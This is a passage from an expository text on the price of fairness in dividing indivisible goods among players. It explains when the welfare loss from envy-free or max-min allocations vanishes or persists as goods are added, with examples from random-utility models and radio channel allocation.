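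The simulations with a fixed number of players used either 2 or 32 players and up to 2,048 goods. Glazner and Leshem calculated an upper bound by allowing players to share goods, and a lower bound by rounding the shared goods to whole ones. They report that both bounds move towards Kμ/N as goods are added.

### Differences that do not average out

The model assumes that no player generally values goods more highly than other players do, and that a player's utilities for different goods are independent. Real players often violate both assumptions.

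Differences between goods do little to prevent the loss from vanishing. Dickerson and colleagues allow a good to be valuable to everyone, as long as each player is equally likely to value it most. In *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025) let each good have its own distribution of values and still find envy-free allocations with the largest total value. If all players agreed exactly on the value of every good, every allocation would have the same total, so fairness would cause no loss.

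The loss need not vanish when one player consistently values the goods more than another. In an example by Kale and colleagues, one player values each of two goods at 1 and the other values each at 10. The largest possible total is 20, but an envy-free allocation must give each player one good, for a total of 11. The loss is 45% for any even number of such goods.

Random utilities don't remove this loss. Suppose there are two goods per player in a large group, and half the players value each good at a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 3, while the other half draw from 0 to 1. As the group grows, nearly every good can go to someone who values it close to their own maximum. Giving all the goods to the first half then produces the largest total, almost 6 per player. Max-min fairness gives one good to each player in the first half and three to each in the second, so that everyone has almost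 3. The loss therefore tends to 50% as the group grows. In the Rotterdam simulations, a similar difference between cheap and expensive companies kept the price of fairness near 16.7%.

The loss also persists when each player's scale is drawn at random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a player's utilities run up to 3 or up to 1. All players have the same distribution before the toss, but each toss applies to all of a player's goods. That player's utilities for different goods are therefore not independent, and the loss again tends to 50%.

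In *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations*, Bai and Gölz (2021) consider players whose utilities are drawn from different distributions. They multiply each player's utilities by a number chosen so that every player is equally likely to have the highest scaled utility for a good, and then give each good to the player whose scaled utility for it is highest. When the number of goods grows at least in proportion to N ln N, where N is the number of players, this allocation is almost always envy-free, and no player could do better without another doing worse.

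The method still doesn't produce the largest total. With one player on the 0-to-3 scale, one on the 0-to-1 scale and a very large number of goods, it triples the second player's utilities and loses 14% of the largest possible total. Max-min fairness on raw utilities loses 40%, because it also compensates the second player for valuing everything less. Normalising the utilities, where that is appropriate, would bring both losses to zero.

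Some lasting differences between users matter less as the problem grows, because of how utility is measured. Bistritz and Leshem allow radio users to have different signal distributions. A user's data rate depends on the logarithm of signal power, so tripling the power adds at most about 1.6 bits per use of a channel. As the number of channels grows, everyone's best rates rise without limit, and this advantage becomes small by comparison, though very slowly. In their simulations with differing users and correlated channels, the average rate was still more than 85% of the optimum with 50 users. The slowest user did worse than in the simulations with identical users, because someone with a poor signal on every channel gains little from getting their best ones.
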